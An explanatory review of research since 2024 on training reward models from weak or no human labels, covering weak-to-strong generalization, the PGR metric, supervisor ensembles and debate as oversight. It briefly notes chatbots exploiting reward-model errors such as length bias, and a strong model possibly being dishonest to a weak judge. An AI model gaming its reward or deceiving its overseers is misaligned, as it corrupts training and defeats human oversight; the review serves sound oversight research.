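# Training reward models with weak labels or no labels: experiments since 2024

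## The reward modeling gap and how it is measured

A reward model is a language model that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. AI companies use reward models to turn raw language models into chatbots. Human annotators compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it works well as long as the annotators can tell a good answer from a bad one.

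Human annotators may not always be able to judge a model's work reliably. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. Labels on such work would be weak, meaning that they might be better than chance but would contain mistakes that the model itself might not have made. To study this problem, the researchers used a small language model in place of the human annotator, trained a much larger model on its labels, and measured how much of its full ability the larger model still showed. It showed a good deal of that ability on ordinary language tasks but very little on reward modeling. Researchers have since tried to close that gap with better weak labels, taken from several supervisors or from debates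 between models, and with methods that use no human preference labels.

### How a reward model learns from preference pairs

The training data are preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that the annotator chose and an answer y⁻ that they rejected. The reward model r takes the prompt and one answer as input and outputs a single number, r(x, y). Researchers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has one output.

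The scores become predictions through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. It puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

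Training then adjusts the model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing the average loss over the N pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

A pair contributes 0.13 to the sum when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 when the two answers tie, and 2.13 when the rejected answer scores 2 points higher. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) give this as the standard recipe. They also use the usual test, in which the model gets a new pair right if it scores the chosen answer higher. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would score 50%.

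When a reward model is 70% or 75% accurate, its errors don't necessarily average out, because the chatbot trains against it and can learn to exploit any systematic error. The best-known such error is favoring longer answers. Lambert and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and the score reward models give it. This bias could come from the training data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted how often the preferred answer is the longer one in several public datasets. In Anthropic Helpful, a collection of human judgments on helpfulness, it is longer in 59% of pairs. A reward model that went by length alone would do better than chance on that data, and a chatbot trained against it would learn to pad its answers. In RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness, the preferred answer is longer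 in only 34% of pairs, so the same reward model would do worse than chance.

Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a chatbot against it. They listed as an open problem whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable during this second stage.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The experiment has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small model on the correct labels for one half of the data, then let it label the other half. This is the weak supervisor.
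2. Fine-tune a larger model on the supervisor's labels, without ever showing it the correct ones. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of what the model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its training data.

The supervisor's labels are probabilities. If the supervisor assigns probability q to answer A being better and the student assigns p, the student's loss on that pair is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. Training therefore pushes the student to copy the supervisor, including its mistakes, and Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data the student should become a perfect copy. The student can improve on the supervisor only by failing to copy it exactly. The hope is that the student already understands the task well from pretraining, and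 so learns the concept behind the labels more easily than the pattern of the supervisor's errors.

The score for the experiment is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 60% of pairs and the strong ceiling, which is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels, is 75%. The gap is 15 points. If the student trained on weak labels reaches 61.5%, it has recovered 1.5 of those points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 1.5 / 15 = 0.10. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

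### Where PGR misleads

A ratio with a small denominator is unstable, and on preference data the denominator is often small. The table compares the invented example with three results from Le and colleagues, who trained reward models from the open Llama and Qwen families on public preference data. They trained the Llama student on the unmodified weak labels. For the Qwen students, they added a term to the loss that encouraged confident predictions.

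| Case | Weak supervisor | Strong ceiling | Student | Gain in points | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60.00 | 75.00 | 61.50 | 1.50 | 10% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 74.03 | 79.34 | 75.74 | 1.71 | 32% |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 71.05 | 71.31 | 72.77 | 1.72 | 662% |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 87.97 | 88.05 | 89.20 | 1.23 | 1,538% |

The second and third rows show nearly the same gain, but their PGRs differ by a factor of twenty. In the third row, the gap between supervisor and ceiling is only 0.26 points. Retraining the same models with different random seeds moved those two accuracies by more than that (standard deviations of 0.65 and 0.72 points), and with 2,332 test pairs, the sampling error on each is close to a point. The gap, which is the denominator of PGR, is therefore mostly noise and could easily have been negative. Le and colleagues warn about this problem. They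 report PGR only for comparison with earlier work and put more weight on the gain in points.

PGR is meaningless when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls the metric invalid in that case, and for one pair of models it gives a dash instead of a PGR on two of its four tasks.

PGR can also rank a less accurate student above a more accurate one. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used an old network with 56.6% accuracy to supervise two stronger ones. The first student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The second reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. PGR measures how much ability is lost under weak supervision, which makes it a reasonable way to judge a training method but little help in choosing which model to use. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*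 (2024) reports that differences in PGR between its weak models gave no meaningful insight, and uses test accuracy in its main text instead.

PGR also doesn't account for the correct labels used to train the weak supervisor, which could have been used to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, the error of the strong model fine-tuned on those few correct labels divided by the error of the student trained on weak labels. If this ratio is below 1, using a weak supervisor reduced accuracy and wasted computing power. This can happen even when a method has a respectable PGR.

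PGR is still informative when the gap is wide and the test set is large, and it remains the field's common metric. But it is hard to interpret without the three accuracies it is calculated from.

### The results of December 2023

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained on text but not trained as assistants. Pretraining the largest model took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. They tested many supervisor-student pairs on 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and the preference data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

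The student outperformed its supervisor in nearly every pairing. On the language benchmarks, PGR was above 20% even for the weakest supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. On chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.

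On the ChatGPT preference data, PGR was roughly 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Accuracies on this data were roughly between 60% and 72%, so recovering a tenth of the gap raised accuracy by about one point at most.

Part of the reason was overfitting. Models usually overfit when they see the same examples repeatedly, but these students went through the data only once. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of that single pass as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR, but finding that moment requires the true labels, which are assumed to be unavailable. Burns and colleagues call stopping this way cheating and use it only as a diagnosis.

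"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tried two remedies on the preference data. One was bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on. It helped with chess but not with reward modeling. The paper offers a reasonable explanation: bootstrapping replaces one big step with several small ones, which helps only if small steps work better than big ones. They did in chess, but in reward modeling PGR was about equally poor for small and big steps.

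Generative finetuning did help, adding about 10 to 20 points of PGR. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of the prompts and answers in the preference data, with no information about which answers people had preferred. The aim was to make the task more salient, so that the model would more readily pick out the intended concept from examples rather than another concept that also fits them. The comparison was fair because the ceiling model went through the same extra step. However, the paper notes that people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have learned something from them that a real weak supervisor could not have supplied.

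Generative finetuning and early stopping on the true labels together raised PGR to about 30 to 40%, the study's highest figure for reward modeling and in the range of the language and chess results. Early stopping on the true labels is not possible in practice, so the figure for a usable method is between 20 and 30%.

The preprint of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* concluded that naive RLHF "will likely" scale poorly to superhuman models. The conference version (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) changed "will likely" to "may" but kept the same numbers for reward modeling.

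### Reasons the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment differs from human supervision of superhuman models, and both suggest the results are too optimistic.

They call the first imitation saliency. Future models will have read an enormous amount of human writing and will be very good at predicting what a person would say. Such a model can easily learn what the annotator would answer, perhaps more easily than which answer is better. The strong students of 2023 were much less familiar with the errors of small language models, and larger students agreed less with their supervisors than smaller ones did, on preference data as well as on language tasks. A human supervisor's errors could be much easier to copy than a small model's.

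The second is pretraining leakage. The pretraining text already contains human judgments on many of these tasks, for instance in forum discussions where people say which of two replies was more useful. The weak labels only had to bring out those judgments. Superhuman knowledge would have no such source and could be harder to bring out. The image experiment partly tested this, because its strong models saw no classification labels in pretraining, and PGR was still 42% and 58%. This is somewhat reassuring about latent knowledge in general, though image recognition is very different from judging chatbot answers.

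They left open why reward modeling did so much worse than the language benchmarks. People disagree about which answer is better, so the test labels are noisy, and for this reason Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on older preference test sets at between 60 and 70%. Random errors in the test labels would make PGR harder to measure, but they would not lower it. If a random fraction e of the labels is wrong, a true accuracy of a is measured as e + (1 − 2e)a. Every difference between two accuracies then shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, so PGR, which is a ratio of such differences, stays the same. Real disagreement is not random, though. It is concentrated on close calls, and it affects training as well as testing.

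Salience looks like the better explanation, since the only legitimate remedy that worked was meant to increase it. But the evidence is thin, and the authors did not claim to have settled the question.

The low score was not peculiar to OpenAI's data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used public chat preference data and two small open models, chosen partly because the gap between them was substantial. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand, and their best PGR was 0.23. Recovery can be well above 10%, though. The Llama students of Le and colleagues recovered between 32 and 99% of the gap on three helpfulness datasets with no special method. Those gaps were only 2 to 5 points wide, and the students had already been trained as assistants, so the two sets of results don't really conflict.

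### Three kinds of human labels

Many later papers say that a method matches human labels. How impressive that is depends on the labels.

Golden labels are the labels a study treats as correct. They may come from an answer key or from the best human judgment the researchers could get. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) tested reward models on Alpaca, a set of user queries with two answers each, and used the majority vote of four annotators as the golden label. For a set of math problems, it used another language model to check the intermediate steps of each solution, so golden labels can depend partly on a language model's judgment. A method that matches training on golden labels has reached the strong ceiling, a PGR of 1.

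Crowdsourced labels are cheaper but worse. The Alpaca training set has only one annotation per pair. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these labels, it agreed with the four-person majority on 65.5% of test pairs. A method that beats this result does better than one annotator's quick judgment, but it may still be far below what the model could do with good data.

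Production-grade labels are the human preference labels that a laboratory uses to train the models it releases. Anthropic, for example, describes its production data as a dataset used for training the publicly released Claude models. For anyone who wants to replace human annotators in practice, the comparison with these labels matters most, because these are the labels a new method would have to replace. This comparison is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since the data are private.

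Labels can be both "golden" and "production-grade", since the first term describes their role in an experiment and the second describes their quality. The ChatGPT data in the 2023 study were both, because OpenAI had collected them for its product and Burns and colleagues treated them as the truth. The gap they found was therefore measured against production-grade labels, so a later success measured against crowdsourced labels does not close it.

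### RewardBench

PGR needs a test set, and before 2024 there was no good public one for reward models. Researchers mostly used the leftover test portions of old preference datasets, on which the highest achievable accuracy was low. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench to replace them. Most of its pairs have a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The four main sections hold 2,985 pairs and cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning. The hard chat pairs include rejected answers that read well but respond to a slightly different prompt. The safety pairs test for two mistakes, helping with a dangerous request and refusing a harmless one because it contains an alarming word. The old preference test sets form a fifth section, which has half the weight of each of the others. The best model in the 2024 paper scored 89.0 overall, with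 96.9 on ordinary chat and 76.8 on hard chat.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a separate test from the original, and scores on the two are not comparable. The researchers wrote or collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased queries from real users. The first version reused prompts from public benchmarks that newer models may have seen in pretraining. For most prompts in the new version, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%, compared with 50% on the original. Models score about 20 points lower on the new version.

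Malik and colleagues also tested whether a high benchmark score predicts how well a reward model works in practice. The score was a good guide when they used the reward model to pick the best of several finished answers, but it was less reliable for RLHF. In RLHF, a reward model built from a different family of language models than the chatbot could give markedly worse results, regardless of its benchmark rank.

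## Experiments with several weak supervisors

A student trained on one supervisor's labels can learn that supervisor's mistakes. One remedy is to combine labels from several supervisors, so that when one is wrong, the others can outvote it. Researchers have tried several forms of this since early 2024, almost always on tasks other than reward modeling. How much it can help depends mainly on whether the supervisors make the same mistakes.

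### When a majority vote helps

Suppose three supervisors each label preference pairs correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are right (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so it is right 64.8% of the time. With nine such supervisors, it would be right 73.3% of the time. Under the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, if voters are independent and better than chance, the accuracy of the majority approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

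If three supervisors are each right on 60% of the pairs and make exactly the same errors, their majority vote is also right on 60%. If every error were shared by exactly two supervisors, those two would outvote the third on 60% of the pairs, and the majority would be right on only 40%. With the most favorable overlap, it would be right on 90%. So the accuracy of the vote can't be predicted well from the accuracy of the individual supervisors.

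When a student trains on many examples, random labeling errors partly cancel out, even with a single supervisor, because they have no pattern to learn. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward longer answers, do more damage. A vote removes them only if the supervisors have different biases, since three reward models that all favor longer answers will agree on the same wrong labels.

### How often language models make the same errors

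Language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed.

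Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the same problem on preference pairs. Nine large models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On RewardBench φ was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring this above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

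The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs. Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge reached 95.5%, but finding that judge requires correct labels, which aren't always available. Weighting the judges' votes by their accuracy didn't help, and neither did a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of disagreements. Choosing judges from different companies is also not enough to make them independent. On a separate language task, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

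These judges were large prompted models. Small models trained as supervisors might be less correlated, and so might people. On three language tasks with 100 human labels per question, Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate is rough because it treats annotators as interchangeable. If it is about right, experiments that use language models in place of people understate how much several human supervisors could add.

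### Three methods from 2024

The first methods differed in how they decided which label to trust. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) used specialist supervisors for image recognition, each of which had learned only some of the categories. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the student on labels from a generalist supervisor.
2. Let every specialist label each image, and keep the label closest to the student's current prediction.
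3. Discard labels that look wrong. For this, train a separate student on each specialist's labels, and drop an image if that student clearly disagrees with the specialist or with the main student.
4. Retrain the main student on what remains, then repeat with a larger number of narrower specialists.

If the right specialist had labeled each image, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised label accuracy by more than 5 points. The second step achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists, the student's PGR was more than 15% higher than with one supervisor.

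Liu and Alahi trained no reward model, and they say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to reward modeling. One reason for doubt is that a preference pair has only two possible labels, so agreement between a specialist and the student is less informative than it is with a thousand image categories. If even one specialist agrees with the student, the second step returns the student's own label, so the specialists can correct the student only when they all disagree with it.

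A later test on text was inconclusive. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to classifying product reviews and answering medical exam questions. It beat a plain average of the supervisors' labels in three of seven comparisons and lost in four, and only one difference exceeded a point.

In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the student learn how much its supervisors disagree. For each label k, the student outputs a positive number α_k instead of a probability. These numbers work like counts of votes. Counts of 9 and 1 give the same 90% probability as counts of 90 and 10, but represent less certainty. When a supervisor chooses label k, the main part of the loss is log α₀ − log α_k, where α₀ is the sum of the counts. This is the ordinary cross-entropy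 loss applied to the probability α_k/α₀. The method adds a second term that penalizes the student for being certain of a label that the supervisor did not choose.

They tested this on science questions, where the model had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct. Five small models, with accuracies between 68.5% and 73.1%, supervised a model with 7 billion parameters and a ceiling of 89.8%. The best student with a single supervisor reached 84.3%. Training on all five sets of labels in the ordinary way gave 85.3%, and the Bayesian method gave 86.6%. All three results used the extra loss term from Burns and colleagues that reinforces the student's confident predictions. Without it, the ordinary and Bayesian methods performed almost equally, at 83.2% and 83.1%.

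Cui and colleagues also report that their supervisors gave the same answer on about 75% of the questions, and take this as a sign that they complement one another well. But independent models that were each right 71% of the time would agree on only about 59% of the questions. Agreement of 75% implies an error correlation of about 0.39, which, by the formula above, makes the five supervisors worth about two independent ones. This is close to what Kohli found for much larger models.

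The same paper includes a preference optimization step that did not involve human preferences. The task was to extract details such as restaurant names from spoken commands. The student generated several outputs, and the researchers treated the one to which the supervisors assigned the highest probability as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They then trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The student's score rose from 0.721 to 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between runs of about 0.015. The study did not train a reward model or a chatbot.

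When Jeon and colleagues retested the Bayesian method, the student was less accurate than its supervisors in all seven text comparisons. They wrote their own version of the code, which may explain part of this. Their supervisors were also copies of one small model trained with different random seeds, while the original study used five different models. The method may need more varied supervisors, since it did slightly better than plain averaging (44.2% against 43.4%) on image recognition, where the supervisors had three different architectures.

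The third method, from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, needs only one supervisor. The supervisor answers each question several times, with the answer options reordered or the question reworded. If it answers 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 2% to five versions of a math question, those answers get probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. In one version of the method, the researchers trained the student only on the half of the questions whose answers had the lowest entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the answers are all the same. In the other, they kept every question but gave frequent answers more weight in the loss. In the example, the two frequent answers would each get a weight of 0.42 and the rare one 0.16.

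The study covered question answering only. Filtering usually helped, sometimes by a lot. On a test of everyday moral judgments, a Llama 3 student trained on all the labels scored 60.5%, below its supervisor's 79.0%, while one trained on the filtered labels scored 80.9%. But the filtered training set contained several versions of each question, so part of the gain on some tests came from having more examples. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, filtering raised a Llama 2 student's score from 44.4% to 50.0%. When the researchers cut the filtered set to the size of the original one, the student scored only 44.6%.

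For preference data, the method's main limit is that it detects uncertainty but not consistent bias. Showing a supervisor the two answers in both orders would reveal a bias toward whichever comes first, but a supervisor that always prefers the longer answer would still pass the filter.

### EnsemW2S

The 2024 methods used their supervisors as they were. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead trained the supervisors one after another, focusing each one's training on what the earlier ones got wrong. They took this idea from AdaBoost, a classic method for combining weak classifiers, and applied it to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time.

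The supervisors, called experts in the paper, learn from questions with correct answers. Every token in those answers starts with the same weight. The method then proceeds in rounds.

1. Draw tokens at random, with heavier tokens more likely to come up, and train a new expert on them. The rest of each answer stays in place as context, but does not count toward the loss.
2. Calculate the expert's error ε, the share of tokens it predicts wrongly, counting each token by its weight.
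3. Compare ε with ε_pre, the error of the same model before any fine-tuning. If the expert is no better, stop.
4. Give the expert a voting weight of α = log((1 − ε)/ε) + log(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre)).
5. Multiply the weight of every token it got wrong by e^α, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.

If the untrained model gets 60% of tokens wrong and the new expert gets 30% wrong, the expert's voting weight is log(0.7/0.3) + log(0.6/0.4) = 1.25. Each token the expert got wrong then counts 3.5 times as much relative to the others, so the next expert will see those tokens more often. Standard AdaBoost has only the first logarithm, so it cannot use an expert that is wrong more than half the time. With the second logarithm, an expert only has to do better than the untrained model.

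To label a new question, the method has all the experts predict the next token and adds up their probabilities, multiplied by their voting weights. It samples a token from this weighted sum, passes it back to all the experts, and repeats until the answer is complete. On multiple-choice questions, it selects the option that best matches this answer. The student trains on these labels and on the experts' own correctly labeled data, which Burns and colleagues did not give their student.

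Agrawal and colleagues try to prove that the ensemble's error on its training data falls exponentially as experts are added. The proof assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of words in a sentence, and that every expert beats the untrained model. Even on those assumptions, it doesn't work as written. It bounds the error by a product with one factor per expert, so each factor has to be below 1 for the bound to shrink. By the paper's own algebra, each factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε_pre), which is above 1 whenever the expert beats the untrained model. In the example it is 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The bound therefore grows with every expert and guarantees nothing, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

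In the main experiments, up to five experts with 3 billion parameters each supervised a student with 7 billion. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family. The tests were multiple-choice questions on science (ARC), cause and effect (Quartz) and mathematics (Math-MC). In half of the experiments, the correctly labeled questions were a random sample. In the other half, they were the easy questions, and the student was tested on hard ones. The table gives the student's accuracy in percent.

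| Test | Trained on correct labels only | Plus labels from one expert | Plus labels from EnsemW2S | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 56.04 | 56.74 | 58.70 | 59.39 |
| Quartz, random | 83.47 | 84.95 | 88.10 | 88.78 |
| Math-MC, random | 62.90 | 62.90 | 65.00 | 65.87 |
| ARC, easy to hard | 45.42 | 45.39 | 46.67 | 51.19 |
| Quartz, easy to hard | 82.48 | 83.29 | 85.71 | 87.50 |
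| Math-MC, easy to hard | 49.00 | 55.86 | 59.74 | 60.91 |

The ensemble improved on a single expert by 1.3 to 3.9 points, and on the random splits it brought the student to within a point of the ceiling. In four of the six rows, labels from a single expert added less than a point to the score the student had already reached with the correct labels, so most of the benefit of weak supervision in those rows came from the ensemble.

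The voting weights seem essential. When the researchers gave five experts equal votes, the ensemble was usually no better than one expert, and on Quartz it was 5 points worse. The gains were also smaller with weaker models. Across 15 pairs of older Pythia models on randomly split Quartz questions, the student improved by 0.2 to 3.3 points, and many students stayed close to 50%.

These experiments all use question answering, and Agrawal and colleagues leave reward modeling to future work. Preference data could be difficult for their method. They note that AdaBoost can perform poorly on noisy data because it puts increasing weight on examples that earlier experts got wrong. In preference data, many of those examples would be close calls on which the annotators themselves disagree, so the training of later experts might concentrate on labels that are nearly arbitrary.

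### Weak ensembles on preference data

None of these four methods was tested on human preferences in its original paper. Jeon and colleagues tested their own method, RAVEN, on them. They trained three weak reward models, with half a billion parameters each, on correct preference labels. These models then labeled new pairs, and the researchers used DPO to train a stronger chatbot, with 7 billion parameters, on those labels. They did not train a strong reward model.

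In two of the three experiments, the supervisors labeled data unlike their own training data. In one, they had learned from judgments of helpfulness but had to judge harmlessness. Supervisors vary more in accuracy under such conditions, so it matters more which of them the student follows. During training, RAVEN learns how much weight to give each supervisor. The student first trains on the pairs that all the supervisors label the same way, with the supervisors weighted equally. It then trains on all the pairs, while RAVEN adjusts the weights to reduce the student's training loss.

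According to the paper, the weights can favor the best supervisor without any correct labels because the student first learns the supervisors' average opinion, and the weights then shift toward whichever supervisor is closest to the student. This works if the average is close to the best supervisor, which the researchers assume. In their image experiments, the best supervisor usually got the highest weight. But if most supervisors shared a bias, the average would share it too, and the weights could shift toward the wrong supervisors.

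GPT-4o scored each chatbot by comparing its answers with those of the same model before DPO and choosing the more harmless or more human-like answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained chatbot's answer.

| Supervisors' data → chatbot's data | One supervisor | Three, equal weights | Three, Bayesian | Three, RAVEN | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
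| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 61.38 | 62.73 | 61.41 | 64.04 | 66.98 |
| Summaries → human-like chat | 67.86 | 68.09 | 68.18 | 70.37 | 83.00 |
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 61.49 | 61.43 | 62.83 | 63.60 | 66.98 |

Simply averaging three supervisors did almost nothing in two of the three experiments, as one would expect from supervisors that differ only in their random seeds and so probably share most of their errors. RAVEN gained between 2.1 and 2.7 points over a single supervisor. The harmlessness tests used 1,000 examples, so the sampling error on each figure is about 1.5 points, and neither of the two harmlessness results is convincing alone. It is somewhat reassuring that RAVEN gained in all three experiments.

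Jeon and colleagues convert these win rates into PGRs of 50 to 59% for RAVEN. These are far above the 10% that Burns and colleagues found for reward models, but the figures are not comparable, because the win rates measure how often GPT-4o picks a chatbot's answers and the 10% is based on how often a reward model's judgments match people's. A single supervisor already had a PGR of 22 to 41% on the win-rate measure, so most of the difference from the 2023 result does not come from using several supervisors.

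## Experiments with debate and critique

An ensemble of weak supervisors can only combine information that the weak models already have. Another approach is to have the strong model help the supervisor choose a label, for instance by pointing out a bug that the supervisor would have missed. But the strong model may be wrong or dishonest, and a weak supervisor may not notice. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 to address this problem. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a small model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the judge should correctly answer questions that it could not have answered alone.

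In a weak-to-strong experiment, the judge is the weak supervisor, and its verdicts become the strong student's training labels. Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with correct answers, and it is unclear how much applies to preferences.

### From a debate to a training label

Sang, Wang and colleagues ran one of the first such experiments in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024). Models judged whether proposed answers to science exam questions from the SciQ dataset were correct. The weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters. A Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters played both debaters and was also the strong student.

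One question was which element organic chemistry is the study of. The proposed answer was "hydrogen", but the correct answer is carbon.

1. One debater has to defend the proposed answer and the other has to attack it. Each writes a short argument.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and rewrites its own. This happens twice, which makes three rounds in total.
3. The supervisor reads the latest argument from each side. In this case, one side argued that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms, and the other that organic chemistry studies compounds that contain carbon.
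4. The supervisor replies "Yes" if it thinks the proposed answer is correct and "No" if it does not. Here it replied "Yes".
5. A simple rule turns "Yes" into the label 1, and the student trains on the question with "hydrogen" marked as correct.

The label is wrong, and the debate seems to have caused the mistake. The same supervisor rejected hydrogen when it was given the question without any arguments. The argument for hydrogen was true if one counts atoms, but it was irrelevant to the question.

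### Early results on science questions

This example was one of several failures. Sang and colleagues also tried a simpler form of help, in which the strong model wrote background notes on the question without taking a side. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
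| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Background notes | 74.9 | 84.8 |
| Background notes, 11 runs combined | 76.8 | 85.1 |

Debate made the supervisor slightly worse, and more rounds only brought it back to about where it had started. The student hardly changed. Background notes raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7 points and the student's by 2, so the strong model did have information that the supervisor could use. Sang and colleagues suggest that a 1.8-billion-parameter model could not follow a long exchange of arguments, and that base models are poor debaters because they don't follow instructions well. They also suspect that debate suits subjective questions better than factual ones.

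The same study tested ensembles, separately from debate and with older GPT-2 models. The researchers trained many copies of the weak supervisor on different random samples of the data and combined their predictions, a method called bagging. With 17 copies of the smallest model, the supervisor's accuracy rose from 66.1% to 68.9%. Larger students benefited less, with gains of 1.9 points for the next model up, 1.2 for the one after that, and zero for the largest. With seven copies of a somewhat larger supervisor, the two students gained 1.0 and 0.8 points.

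Standard AdaBoost, which Agrawal and colleagues later modified for EnsemW2S, raised the supervisor's accuracy by only 0.1 points and made every student slightly worse. The third model in the sequence was right only 52% of the time, because its training examples were mostly ones that were hard for the first two.

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained the supervisor to use a debate, whereas Sang and colleagues had shown the arguments to a chat model with no training for the task. Lang and colleagues included the arguments in the supervisor's input both when they fine-tuned it on correct labels and when it labeled new examples. They combined several such supervisors because a single small model made poor use of long arguments. The strong student did better with this combination on the language benchmarks that OpenAI had released with its weak-to-strong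 code. Those benchmarks include a set of preference pairs from Anthropic but consist mostly of tasks with right answers, so an overall gain on them is only weak evidence of a gain on preferences.

A third paper, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2024), proposes training the strong model on a judge's ratings of its explanations. The paper's reward modeling results cannot count as evidence, because it names no data for that task, only for language tasks and chess puzzles, and its figures are the ones that Burns and colleagues had published nine months earlier. None of its ablations removes debate, so the results on other tasks don't show whether debate helped.

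### When a weak judge benefits

Debate has worked best when the debaters can see information that the judge cannot. Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate the answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. According to a summary by MATS, an AI safety research program, language-model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, against 48% for a naive baseline, and human judges reached 88%, against 60%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because it could have helped the dishonest side just as much.

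These debaters could quote the hidden text, though, so the judge gained evidence as well as arguments. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat direct answering on questions of this kind but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Preference labeling is usually closer to the second case, since the annotator can read the prompt and both answers in full.

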